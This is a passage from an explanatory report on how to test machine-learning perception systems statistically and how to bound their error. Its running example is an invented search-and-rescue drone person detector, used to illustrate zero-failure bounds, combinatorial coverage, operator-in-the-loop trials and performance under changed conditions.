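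A tester can save effort by taking more cases from the conditions that contribute most to the uncertainty, as long as they weight the results afterwards. The textbook rule, Neyman allocation, makes the number of tests in each condition proportional to φᵢ√(*e*ᵢ(1 − *e*ᵢ)), where φᵢ is the condition's weight and *e*ᵢ its error rate. Out of 1,000 tests of the invented detector, that puts about 350 in clear daylight, 310 at dusk or night and 340 in rain or snow. The detector would fail about 9% of these tests, and weighting the results brings the estimate back to 5%. (Wiesbrock and Großmann print the rule without the square root, which would put more than half of the tests in rain or snow.) The tester first has to estimate the error rates from a small random trial, since they are unknown before testing.

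It is still unclear how well this works on a real system. A German research project on railway object detection tried an early version on simulated scenes, and Wiesbrock says his next step is a detailed trial on a concrete AI system, with a comparison against conventional methods. The results also depend on the probabilities chosen by whoever builds the model. If they underestimate how often it rains, even a large random sample will repeat the mistake.

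### What a run without failures can support

The arithmetic is simpler when a system passes every test. If its true error rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An error rate is hard to reconcile with a clean run if it would produce one less than 5% of the time. Setting the chance to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

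*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 299 failure-free tests, the limit falls just below 1%. The tester needs 2,995 such tests to bring it below 0.1%.

*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies this to software that estimates customers' ages at self-service tills. It rearranges the formula to find the number of tests needed for a given confidence *c* and error rate *p*, *n* = ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*), and rounds the results up to 60, 600 and 1,500 under-age faces for error rates of 5%, 0.5% and 0.2%. The paper calls the calculation a rule of thumb because it assumes that every face is equally likely to cause an error.

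Random sampling from the operating profile largely removes that problem. Some scenes are harder than others, but before the draw each test has the same chance of failing, which is the weighted error *E*, so the limit applies to *E*. The limit for any single condition is much looser. Of 299 random tests of the invented detector, only about 45 would take place in rain or snow, and 45 tests without a failure support only the claim that the error there is below 6.4%. If a tester picks the scenes by hand, the limit doesn't apply to the profile.

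Independence is easier to lose. Suppose a crew takes 299 video frames on 13 flights, each with one volunteer lying in one place. If the detector finds the volunteer in one frame, it will probably find him in the next. In the extreme case, where all frames from a flight succeed or fail together, the crew has run only 13 independent tests, and the upper limit is 21% instead of 1%. Each test should therefore use a fresh place and, as far as possible, a fresh person.

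Requiring a run with no failures can also reject a good system. A detector with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of passing 299 tests without a failure. Allowing one failure raises the required number of tests to 473. With the 1,990 tests from Wiesbrock's second formula and up to 12 failures allowed, the same detector has about an 80% chance of passing. The choice between running fewer tests with no failures allowed and running more tests with some allowed depends on how much each test costs and how much harm comes from rejecting a good system.

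A detector that boxes every boulder would pass a test that counts only missed walkers. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues address this problem by setting the threshold so that the software flags every under-age face in the test, then measuring how many adults can pass without a manual check. In their simulation, 82% of adults passed when the test contained 60 under-age faces, 71% when it contained 600, and 77% when it contained 1,500. The figure was lowest with 600 because that set happened to include one extreme estimate, which pushed the threshold up. They acknowledge that choosing the threshold after seeing the results can make the software look more reliable than it is. For the invented detector, the developer should fix the threshold before the test, and the tester should count false boxes as well as missed walkers. The Department of Defense gives a similar warning about a hypothetical chemical-attack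 detector. If contractors are rewarded for catching attacks, training will tend to raise the number of false alarms, possibly until nobody can use the device.

### The price of a wide envelope

The 299 tests that support an average error rate are enough for an envelope of any width, as long as the tester can sample the whole profile. A wider envelope needs more tests when the authority wants assurance about particular conditions inside it. If the tester simplifies the eight factors behind the invented detector's 51,840 combinations to three levels each, 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations remain.

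| Claim at 95% confidence | Failure-free tests |
|---|---|
| Error below 1% on average over the profile | 299 |
| Error below 1% at each level of each factor, averaged over the other factors | 897 |
| Error below 1% in every combination, with two factors fixed | 217,971 |
| Error below 1% in every combination | 1,961,739 |

The second row needs relatively few tests because each test counts towards eight levels at once. With 897 tests, the tester can try every level 299 times while varying the other factors at random. That would reveal a detector that is poor at dusk, but it could easily miss one that is poor only when dusk, bracken and a crouching person coincide, because averaging over the other dusk tests would hide the failures.

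Assurance about every combination takes about 1.96 million tests, assuming none fail. A detector with a true error rate of 0.1% in every combination would fail almost 2,000 of them, so a real campaign would have to tolerate failures and run more tests. Fixing two factors cuts the number of tests by eight-ninths. A tester can reduce it further by merging combinations where there is good reason to expect them to share an error rate.

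An authority that needs to cut testing should start by fixing the factors that the operator controls. The rescue crew sets the camera angle and height, so approving only one angle and one height band would reduce flexibility somewhat but not flying hours. Fixing light and season would save just as many tests, but it would ground the detector for most of the year.

### Covering pairs of conditions

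Software testers use *pairwise testing* to deal with large numbers of combinations in far fewer tests. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes it as using a test set that contains every combination of values for every two factors. Eight factors with three values each form 28 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, which makes 252 value pairs. Each test covers 28 of them, and fifteen well-chosen tests can cover all 252. Testers call such a set a *covering array*, and they can extend the idea to triples or larger groups.

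The saving depends on the assumption, stated in *TestifAI* (2026), that most failures involve only a few factors at a time. If the invented detector fails whenever the camera points straight down, or on every person lying in bracken, at least one of the fifteen pairwise tests will reveal it. But the tests may well miss a failure that occurs only when four factors take particular values, because fifteen tests can include at most 15 of the 81 combinations of values for any four factors.

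Full coverage also depends on how the tester defines the factors. *M³-Test* (2026), on models that answer questions about images, notes that treating all image changes as one factor and all text changes as another forces the tester to run every combination of the two. Splitting each factor into the type of change and its strength allows a smaller array, but with a weaker guarantee. If a tester merges the detector's eight factors into four with nine values each, pairwise coverage takes at least 81 tests instead of 15. Both test sets would have 100% pairwise coverage, so the percentage means little without the list of factors and their values.

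Researchers disagree about whether the method suits learned systems. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) recommends it because it scales to large input spaces and can reveal problems that appear only when components interact. The method uses sets instead of probability distributions and checks which combinations are present and which are missing. Wiesbrock objects that dropping the distributions makes the results invalid as statements about quality. A learned system will always make some mistakes, so a single failure does not prove it defective, and the authority needs to know how often failures occur. A test set that represents rare and common combinations equally is not enough to estimate that rate without further information.

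Wiesbrock and Großmann support this with two experiments. In one, they chose test images for an object detector to cover pairs, triples and then groups of four labels. The stricter the coverage requirement, the more the mix of selected images differed from the original data. In the other, they tested a network that recognises attributes of pedestrians and whose developer reported an accuracy of about 0.955. Choosing test data evenly across combinations of attributes produced a markedly different score. Matching the overall frequency of each attribute brought the score much closer to the developer's figure, even when they estimated the frequencies from public statistics and their own experience. Modelling the dependencies between attributes brought it closer still. *On a Systematic Test of ML-Based Systems* (Grube, Massah and colleagues, 2024), which Wiesbrock and Großmann co-wrote, likewise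 finds that the make-up of the test data strongly affects the result.

These experiments show that selection changes the score. They are weaker evidence that the probability model gives the right score, because they used the developer's own figure as the benchmark and the test images came from the same collection, while a street camera might record quite different pedestrians.

The objection also doesn't affect the main use of pairwise testing, which is finding failures. Random sampling often misses failures that occur only under rare conditions. If a pair of conditions occurs in one flight in a thousand, 299 random tests have only a 26% chance of including it, while a covering array always includes it. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) uses combinatorial selection this way, to choose which of a very large number of subgroups to search for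 systematic errors. The Department of Defense wants test data both to cover the whole intended mission and to be statistically representative of it, but one set of tests will rarely do both well.

So the rescue service should run a covering array first, investigate any failures, and then estimate the error rate from a fresh random sample. Wiesbrock does allow the tester to reuse the results of a combinatorial test, weighted by the operating profile, if every combination that matters in practice has at least one test. The confidence calculation then has to change. With fifteen tests this would not work, because most of the 6,561 combinations would have no result to weight.

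Some researchers measure coverage of a network's artificial neurons instead of its operating conditions. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes DeepCT, a method that generates inputs until they activate the required combinations of neurons. *M³-Test* cites later work in which higher neuron coverage was not reliably associated with finding more defects, so it judges a test set by the failures the set exposes. An authority should be equally cautious about a high neuron-coverage figure, which also has no direct connection to light, terrain or weather.

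### Testing the operator along with the software

All these calculations treat the detector as if it worked alone, although the operator is part of the test article. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a panel at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in Seoul, compares two systems using illustrative percentages rather than trial results. The first has an algorithm that is 95% reliable, but its users struggle to make up for its errors. The second has an algorithm that is 90% reliable and works better with its users. The first system may be significantly less reliable in practice.

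It is easy to see how the order could reverse. Let *a* be the share of walkers that the detector boxes, *r* the share of correct boxes that the operator acts on, and *s* the share of unboxed walkers that the operator spots in the plain video. The team then finds

*ar* + (1 − *a*)*s*

of the walkers in view. Suppose one version of the invented detector boxes 95% of them, but so many false boxes clutter the screen that the operator dismisses a tenth of the correct ones and never has time to look elsewhere. The team finds 85.5%. A second version boxes only 90%, and its cleaner display lets the operator act on 98% of the correct boxes and spot half of the walkers that the software missed. That team finds 93.2%.

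Helmer, of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, told the session that many systems rely on a person to correct the machine's errors, but that testers generally do not check whether people succeed. Testers also often overlook cases where a person overrides a correct output. In the formula, these are assumptions about *s* and *r*, and both need measuring.

Helmer and colleagues note that AI testing usually relies on very large numbers of runs, but most systems can be tested with tens of human participants at best. If 30 operators each handled one search without a mistake, the zero-failure formula would support a claimed error rate no lower than 9.5%. Each could review 100 scenes instead, but the resulting 3,000 decisions would not be independent, because a careless or tired operator will make the same kind of mistake repeatedly. The panel saw no validated way to replace the participants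 with simulated ones.

A practical compromise is to measure *a* in thousands of tests without an operator and use the few operators' time to measure *r* and *s*. The detector misses few walkers in clear daylight, so the tester can include many scenes with a missed walker and correct for their frequency afterwards. But operators who meet a missed walker every few minutes may watch the plain video more closely than they would on a real search. The tester should also measure *r* and *s* separately for each major condition, since people tire at night, when the detector also gets worse.

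The Department of Defense adds that testers cannot judge human-machine teams by outcomes alone, because the tests cover too few situations. It wants testers to record what each team member knew and whether decisions rested on valid reasons. For the invented detector, an eye tracker could show whether an operator wrongly rejected a box after examining it or never looked at it. The first mistake might call for a sharper image and the second for fewer boxes. Knowing which occurred also gives the tester some basis for predicting results in untested scenes.

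### Wording the result

A report of a bounded result should name the test article, the envelope, the way the tester chose the cases, the number of tests and failures, and the confidence that they support. It should also state which conditions and which parts of the team the figure leaves out. For the invented detector, suppose that 1,000 independent trials in clear daylight produce ten misses. The counterpart of the zero-failure formula for ten failures gives an upper limit of 1.7%, and the tester could write:

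> Detector version 2.3, with its standard camera and a fixed threshold, missed 10 walkers in 1,000 independent trials and drew three false boxes per flight hour. The trials were drawn at random to match the rescue service's clear-daylight searches over open country at 30 to 120 metres. The result supports an average miss rate below 1.7% at 95% confidence for that mix of searches, but not for any single terrain or posture, or for dusk, night, rain or snow. It also does not cover the operator's decisions, which a separate trial with 24 operators covers.

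## Testing how far performance carries beyond the tested conditions

The rescue service in the invented example now knows its detector's miss rate in clear daylight over its own hills. Its crews will soon want to know whether the detector still works after snow, or over the limestone of the next county. Testers can measure how far the detector's performance carries to new conditions, but each measurement covers only the kinds of change they try.

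### Guarantees for new cases and for new conditions

Learning theory gives firm guarantees for new cases from the same conditions. Condurache's bound covered a rule that makes no mistakes on its training examples. Real detectors make some, and a companion result allows for them. Suppose that a developer chooses among *C* candidate rules using *m* examples drawn independently from one distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's true error rate is within

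√( ln(2*C*/δ) / (2*m*) )

of its error rate on the examples. For a million candidates, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is about three percentage points. Four times as many examples would halve it.

This guarantee covers only the average error, so the error in rare conditions can be much higher. If the average error is *E*, the error in a condition that makes up a share φ of cases can be as high as *E*/φ. A detector that misses 1% of pedestrians overall could miss half of them in a condition that makes up 2% of cases, or all of them in one that makes up 1%. Nobody would notice until that condition became common. Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, warns that the error can be arbitrarily large if real use concentrates on a region that the training data cover poorly.

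Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derive a limit on the error after conditions change. They call the original conditions the source, *S*, and the new ones the target, *T*. For any classifier *h* from a set of candidates,

ε_T(*h*) ≤ ε_S(*h*) + ½*d*(*S*, *T*) + λ

The term ε_S(*h*) is the error rate under the source conditions, which ordinary testing measures.

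The divergence *d* measures how different the two sets of conditions are, judged by how often the candidates disagree with each other. Any two candidates disagree about some share of images, and half the divergence is the largest change in that share between source and target for any pair. A tester can estimate it from unlabelled images by training another classifier to tell the two sets apart. If that classifier wrongly sorts a share *a* of the summer images and a share *b* of the winter ones, the estimate of half the divergence is 1 − (*a* + *b*). This is zero if the classifier can only guess, and ten percentage points if it errs on 45% of each set. Strictly, the classifier should be the best one from a particular family, the rules that mark where two candidates disagree, but testers can usually only approximate it. A poor approximation makes the estimate too low.

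λ is the lowest sum of source and target error rates that any single candidate achieves. It is small if one candidate does well on both. Calculating λ requires correct labels for target images, because the sum includes the candidate's error rate on them. A tester with enough labelled target images could measure ε_T(*h*) directly and would not need the bound.

Unlabelled images cannot fill the gap. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which source and target points alternate along a line. Say there are 100 of each, and every source point is labelled "no person" and every target point "person". Each candidate rule picks a cut-off and answers "person" for everything to its left. A cut-off at the far left is right about every source point, and one at the far right is right about every target point. Because the points alternate,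 the two sets look almost identical, and half the divergence is only 1%. But no cut-off is right about both sets, so λ is 99%, and a rule that is perfect on the source points gets at least 99 of the 100 target points wrong.

The paper proves that no learning method can avoid this by making better use of the unlabelled images. Even when the correct label for each image never changes, a guarantee has to assume that the target conditions look similar to the source and also that a single rule works on both.

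For the invented detector, λ for snow is probably small, because people recognise a walker on snow as easily as on grass, which suggests that one rule could handle both. But the divergence is large. A neural network can tell snowy hillsides from green ones almost perfectly, so half the divergence is close to 100 percentage points and the limit on the error is above 100%. The bound therefore can't support approval for snow, but it doesn't show that the detector would fail there. It is more informative about small changes, such as a new valley with the same vegetation.

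### Reweighting results to a new profile

When only the mix of conditions changes, the invented service can recalculate its error from existing results, as with the wet year that raised the figure from 5.0% to 6.75%. A tester who has individual results can do the same by weighting each test by its condition's share of the new profile divided by that condition's share of the tests.

Suppose that two of the detector's 1,000 tests took place over lying snow, which makes up 10% of the profile for a hard winter. Each of the two tests gets a weight of 0.10/0.002 = 50, so a single miss raises the estimated error by five percentage points. The calculation is valid, but it uses only two flights to estimate performance over snow.

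If no test took place over snow, the weight would be 0.10/0, which is undefined. The tests then cover only the other 90% of the profile. If the error there is 5%, it contributes 4.5 percentage points to the overall error, and snow adds between zero and ten. The overall error is therefore between 4.5% and 14.5%. Only tests over snow, or a sound theory of how snow affects the detector, can narrow this range. A spreadsheet that drops the empty category and rescales the rest to 100% will show 5%, which is correct only if the error over snow is also 5%.

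Reweighting also assumes that the error within each condition stays the same in the new place. "Low sun over pasture" may contain dark hedges in one county and white stone walls in the next. The tester should check a sample from the new place before relying on old results there. Developers sometimes also reweight training examples to make them resemble the target. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues describe pairs of tasks that look identical in the training data, where reweighting improves the trained model on one task and makes it much worse on the other.

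### Holding out a whole condition

A more direct approach is for the tester to remove every image from one site, season or terrain, ask the developer to train on the rest, and measure the error on the removed images. A random split would not test performance under a new condition, because images from the same flight would end up in both the training and test sets. *Introducing RWDS*, from the Qatari research institute QCRI, presents an object detection benchmark for such tests across climate zones, disaster types and regions.

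The results for the invented detector might look like this.

| Terrain | Miss rate with the terrain in training | Miss rate with the terrain held out |
|---|---|---|
| Pasture | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Moor | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Bog | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Bare rock | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| Scree | 1.3% | 6.1% |
| Open woodland | 1.5% | 9.0% |

On these figures, training on pasture, moor or bog largely carries over to the other two, but only training on people behind branches helps the detector find them. The service could reasonably expect the detector to perform modestly worse over another kind of grassland, and should expect it to perform poorly in an orchard.

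The table has only six data points for predicting performance on a seventh terrain, however many images each row contains. If the seventh were like a random draw from the same pool as the other six, it would have a one-in-seven chance (roughly 14%) of being the hardest, with a miss rate above 9%. With 19 held-out terrains, the chance that a new one is harder than all of them falls to 5%. A tester will find 19 valleys much more easily than 19 terrains, so this design is best suited to questions about new places. It cannot give such a probability for snow if every held-out condition was snow-free, because snow is not a random draw from that pool.

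Holding out every condition in turn would take a lot of work, so it helps to know which ones matter. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes a systematic way to find out. Researchers build one test set that contains every combination of chosen factors. For each combination, they train a fresh model on data that excludes it, keeping the amount of data and all training settings constant. They compare the model's results on test images with and without the excluded combination. For satellite images of aircraft, image resolution, landscape type and hour of day affected both the share of aircraft the model found and the share of its detections that were right. Season affected only the share it found, and the satellite's maximum viewing angle affected neither. A tester could reasonably use fewer flights to test a factor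 like viewing angle, at least for that model and data.

### Equal scores and unequal behaviour

Testing a model trained without scree shows how well the developer's training procedure copes with a missing terrain, but the version that goes into service is a different model and may behave differently. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed how differently models can behave even when ordinary tests cannot tell them apart. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models with equally good test scores but different behaviour elsewhere.

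They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the network's starting values. They also made 30 versions of BiT, a larger model that its developers had already trained on a much bigger image collection. These versions differed only in the random choices of the final training stage. They tested all the models on images artificially degraded at the highest intensity, and on ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects in varied settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between models in brackets.

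| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.3) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Researchers already knew about the drop in average scores, but the extent to which the models differed from one another was a new finding. The ResNet models' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary images, and a model's score on ordinary images was a poor guide to its score on pixelated ones. Pairs of ResNet models disagreed on about half of the ObjectNet images, compared with a quarter of ordinary images of the same kinds of object.

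A medical example is closer to the tester's problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease, again changing only random choices, and excluded images from one of five camera types from training. The versions' scores varied more on 287 images from the unfamiliar camera than on the standard test set of 3,712. The researchers found that the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference. Two versions' confidence matched their accuracy equally well on the four familiar cameras, but the match was clearly different between them on the fifth.

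The work is six years old and its models are small by current standards, but it still affects test design. A developer who retrains the invented detector with a new seed has a new system to test, even if its daylight score is unchanged to a tenth of a point. Results for dusk or snow from the old version don't automatically carry over. The developer can also take advantage of the spread between seeds by training ten versions, testing them all at dusk and keeping the best, without lowering the daylight score. The tester then needs fresh dusk images for the final result, because the best of the ten will have scored well partly by luck.

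So the tester needs two kinds of held-out condition. Retraining repeatedly, with different conditions left out each time, shows which missing conditions the training procedure can generalise to. Testing at a few sites never used for training or selection shows how the test article itself performs somewhere new. The service could reserve three valleys for this and not tell the development team which ones.

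### Testing up to the limit and past it

Height, light and blur vary continuously, so a tester can change them step by step. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* describes a technique in which testers create scenarios that approach or exceed the limits of the operational design domain, and measure how performance declines as conditions get harder. The aim is to find where safe operation ends and how much margin the written limit leaves.

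The invented detector's limit is 120 metres. Altitude, unlike terrain, can be varied in gradual steps, so a tester could fly over the same volunteers at 90, 120, 150 and 180 metres. If the miss rates were 1.1%, 1.6%, 2.9% and 11%, a gust that lifted the drone to 130 metres would matter little. If the miss rate instead jumped to 11% at 130 metres, the authority should lower the limit or require a better altimeter. A person covers 64% as many pixels at 150 metres as at 120, and 44% as many at 180, so shrinking images taken at 120 metres is an easy way to predict the results before flying.

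The tester should push each factor past its limit separately before combining them. *RSPDBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret satellite images, criticises tests of broad shift for changing several factors at once, which makes it hard to attribute a failure to any one defect. If the detector does badly on a winter evening in another county, the cause might be the light, the vegetation or the walkers' clothes. Separate tests miss interactions between factors, though, so the tester still has to try combinations of factors at their limits, such as a low sun at 120 metres.

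Many of these steps are cheaper to simulate in software than to fly. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests models for six satellite-imaging tasks on images with twelve kinds of corruption. According to *RSPDBench*, the severity levels in *REOBench* do not correspond to the specifications of any sensor. This is a serious weakness for an approving authority, which cannot define an envelope in terms such as "blur at level 3". The detector's tester should first measure the blur that the drone's camera produces at various speeds and light levels, then simulate that range and some way beyond it.

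Conditions can also change during a task. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a robotics benchmark, separates shifts that stay fixed throughout an attempt from interventions made while the robot is working. It was created because the usual test set for the same robot tasks closely resembled the training set. For the invented detector, a test flight that starts in cloud would be a fixed shift. Cloud that arrives halfway through a search would be a different test, because the operator would already have an opinion of how reliable the boxes are.

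The Alan Turing Institute cautions that boundary test results may not extend to untested situations. A learned system can also fail in the middle of its envelope, so boundary tests supplement random sampling within the envelope rather than replace it.

### Aircraft in two halves of California

In *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments*, Cody, Adams and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier to decide whether satellite images of Southern California contained an aircraft, then applied it to images of Northern California. The model reached 93% accuracy on the northern images, below the 98% that the operator in their scenario wanted.

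They define an operating envelope for a learned system as the set of all situations to which it can generalise. To find the envelope, they start from an earlier form of the Ben-David bound and look for a distance *d* between data sets that predicts how much the error will rise. A new data set is inside the envelope if its distance from the training data is at most a threshold *d**. They calculate the distance by passing images through an existing neural network, compressing the output to a few numbers, and comparing the distributions of those numbers. To set the threshold, they split the southern images into several parts and measure the distances between them, since parts of the same data set should be close.

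The method's great advantage is that it needs no labels from the new region, so a crew could photograph the next county and get an answer before anyone marks the walkers. But it assumes that everything in the bound except the distance and the source error is constant, including λ, which can't be estimated without labels. In California, the distance would also have given only a weak warning of a five-point shortfall. On a scale where more negative numbers mean greater distance, the northern images averaged −12.1 and the threshold averaged −11.8, and their spreads largely overlapped. The distance worked better for individual images of aircraft, averaging −11.08 for those the model missed and −8.70 for those it found.

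Their other measure compares coverage. They describe each image by twelve features of its colour and brightness, divide each feature into three bands, and note which bands occur with each answer, "aircraft" or "no aircraft". This gives 12 × 3 × 2 = 72 possible pairings. The southern images contain 60 and the northern images 67. Eight of the northern pairings (12%) never occur in the south, and only one southern pairing (2%) never occurs in the north. All the missing pairings involve images with aircraft, so the southern model's training images showed no aircraft in those eight contexts.

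The difference in coverage matches how well models transferred between the two regions. Kuhn, in *Assured Autonomy*, notes that a model trained on the 10,849 northern images lost no performance on the south, while one trained on 21,151 southern images did lose performance on the north. As he says, this seems backwards if more data are always better, but the smaller set had fewer gaps. Lanus and Freeman report a similar pattern for handwritten digits, where models did better on test images whose combinations of features all appeared in training. Two regions are too few to establish a general rule, and colour and brightness happened to matter for this task. For the invented detector, the tester would first have to find out which features matter, for example through the exclusion experiments above.

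Knowing the gaps can also help in deciding what data to collect. Cody and colleagues added small numbers of northern images to the training data and tested on the rest.

| Northern images added to training | Accuracy on the other northern images |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
| 146 or 157 chosen at random | 95% |
| 146 that fill gaps involving the "aircraft" or "no aircraft" label | 96% |
| 157 that fill gaps in any combination of features | 97% |

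Adjusting the southern model on 80% of the northern images raised accuracy to 98%, so 157 well-chosen images gave most of the benefit of several thousand. But their two-point advantage over randomly chosen images may come partly from a change in the test. The chosen images are probably hard ones, and using them for training removes them from the test. If the original model had got all 157 wrong, removing them would raise its accuracy by about 1.4 percentage points without any adjustment to the model. Testing every version on one fixed set of northern images would remove this doubt.

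### When the task around the model changes

Performance can also change when the model's inputs stay the same. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) simulates a vehicle that has to cross a network of roads, some of them mined. A drone films the road ahead, a person or an AI system judges whether the road is clear, and a person or an AI system picks the route. The AI is faster than the person but less consistent, with accuracy that varies widely between terrains.

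The simulation compares different ways of dividing the work between people and an AI, called architectures. In one, people and the AI each classify the terrains they are better at classifying. In another, the AI overrides a person's classification if it disagrees and is more confident by a clear margin. In a third, the AI chooses the route and a person may veto it. The simulation records how long the crossing takes and how many explosives the vehicle hits. The mixed teams' results did not simply fall between those of people alone and the AI alone.

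Singh and Szajnfarber then enlarged the map, keeping the density of explosives and the confidence of both partners the same. The relative performance of some architectures changed greatly, so a buyer who had chosen the best one on a small map could have chosen wrongly for a large one. The architecture, the environment and their interaction all had statistically significant effects. Relative performance may have changed partly because longer routes need more decisions, and architectures differ in how well they recover from errors. With an error rate of 1% per road, the chance of at least one error is 10% over ten roads and 39% over fifty.

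The experiment simulates people with software rules. One architecture, for example, has a trust threshold that changes after each correct AI decision and after each explosion. The results show that map size can matter, but not how much it would matter with real crews. This still affects test planning, because an envelope that describes only images would omit map size. For the invented detector, the corresponding factor is the size of the search area. A crew that does well over two square kilometres may tire, or start dismissing boxes, over twenty. The tester should include search area and flight length in the operator trials, and hold out one of the larger areas.

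### Whether large pretrained models lose less

Developers now usually take a foundation model, already trained on a very large and varied collection of data, and adapt it to their task with a smaller amount of their own. If that broad training covered snow, dusk and limestone, a tester could worry less about them. Results for BiT give some support for this. Pixelation reduced its performance by 31 percentage points, compared with 56 for ResNet-50, although changes in brightness affected the two about equally.

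*EarthShift* (Doerksen and Kerner, 2026) measures how well models for satellite imagery withstand realistic changes. It compares performance on familiar and unfamiliar data, using paired data sets that differ in place, period, sensor or source, as described in *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals* (2026). *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that the performance of all eight foundation models fell by roughly 15 to 20 percent outside their familiar conditions. Models first trained on satellite images were no more robust than those first trained on everyday photographs or those trained only for the task. No model was consistently the best. When Doerksen and Kerner adapted all of each model's parameters, the top three each came first for only one or two types of shift.

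*Beyond Accuracy* reports that, when the pretrained part was kept fixed and only a simple final layer was trained, models pretrained on satellite images had less reliable confidence scores than the others. This held in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity, and the models were always overconfident. An operator who trusts boxes marked "98% sure" would be misled most in the conditions where the detector is already weakest.

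*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that make predictions from tables of records. Performance fell most for childhood lead exposure, where the test population differed in socioeconomic status, and least for voting data from different places. The average gap for models pretrained on real data was only about 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper states that every model lost performance on every data set but also reports slight gains for some, so its smallest differences deserve little weight.

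Model size alone seems to improve robustness only a little. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) compares tissue-microscopy models whose parameter counts span more than three orders of magnitude, and finds a correlation between size and robustness of 0.15 to 0.55, depending on the data set. It attributes robustness mainly to varied training data and good architecture. This explanation fits the results, but the effects of data and architecture are hard to separate from other differences between developers. *MMEarth-Bench* (Gordon, Belongie and colleagues, 2026) finds that pretraining tends to make models more robust when little data is available for the task, which is an advantage for a rescue service with a few thousand images.

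Pretraining also makes held-out tests harder to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a model can look robust because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data. Suppose the invented detector starts from a network trained on photographs from the web, including many from ski resorts. Snow is then not an unseen condition, even if the tester leaves it out of the rescue service's own images. A good score on snow still shows that the detector performs well there, but it is poor evidence that the detector will cope with a condition that was also missing from the web photographs, such as a thermal camera's view of a peat fire.

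The theory has the same gap, because *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (2025) proves guarantees for a pretrained network under changed conditions only if every case that can occur in the test could also have occurred in pretraining. A tester who cannot inspect the pretraining data can't check this. A foundation model may well reduce the loss in a new condition, but the authority has to test that condition to find out. These studies cover specialised models for images and tables, so they don't show how the largest general-purpose models would do.

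### Collecting data across the whole envelope

If generalisation to new conditions is hard to guarantee, developers could try to reduce the number of new conditions a system meets. Dietterich argues for this by contrasting safety engineering with machine learning. Safety engineers define the operational design domain, divide it into scenarios, analyse the hazards in each, and agree on an acceptable risk before they design the system. Machine-learning developers usually gather as much data from as many sources as they can, often including data collected for another purpose. This practice does not ensure that the data cover the domain.

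He proposes that developers deliberately collect training data until they cover every scenario well, with more effort where the risk is higher. They would then check how well the model has learned the function and collect more data where it has not. The goal is accuracy that does not depend on how often each scenario occurs. This is a strict requirement because, if the operating profile could take any form, the worst possible average error equals the error in the worst condition. For the invented detector, that is the 20% error in rain or snow instead of the 5% average over the planned hours. The developer would have to improve the detector in rain, even if rain were rare, or exclude rain from the envelope.

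In return, the authority would no longer have to guess next winter's weather, because a change in the mix of listed conditions could not push the error above the limit. The rescue service would also keep much of what it wanted from generalisation, because the detector would still have to find new people in new places, though only in conditions that its training data cover.

Checking what the model does between its training examples is harder. Dietterich suggests comparing the learned function *f* with a straight line between two neighbouring examples, **x**₁ and **x**₂. The quantity to keep small is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

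| *f*(α**x**₁ + (1 − α)**x**₂) − (α*f*(**x**₁) + (1 − α)*f*(**x**₂)) |

A large value means that the function rises or dips sharply somewhere between the two examples, where no data justify it. He acknowledges that existing methods for calculating this value may not scale to large networks. Photographs pose another problem, because the point halfway between two of them is a double exposure, and a detector's response to it reveals little about real scenes. The check makes more sense for inputs such as speed and altitude, or for simulated images in which one setting, such as sun angle, changes gradually.

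The tools for the rest of the proposal are also incomplete. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls for research into better ways to specify data requirements and collect data that meet them. It finds few public data sets for safety-critical uses. It recommends that each new one divide the task into scenarios and state how severe the harm in each could be, so that developers can try to keep the risk acceptable across a whole range of operating profiles. It also warns that a single model built to withstand every profile may be extremely conservative and perform poorly. For example, a detector tuned to miss nobody in heavy rain might produce far too many false detections on clear days. According to the report, methods that prove properties of networks only work on models orders of magnitude smaller than current perception models, and they often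 can't represent a change of weather at all, because no simple alteration of pixels describes it.

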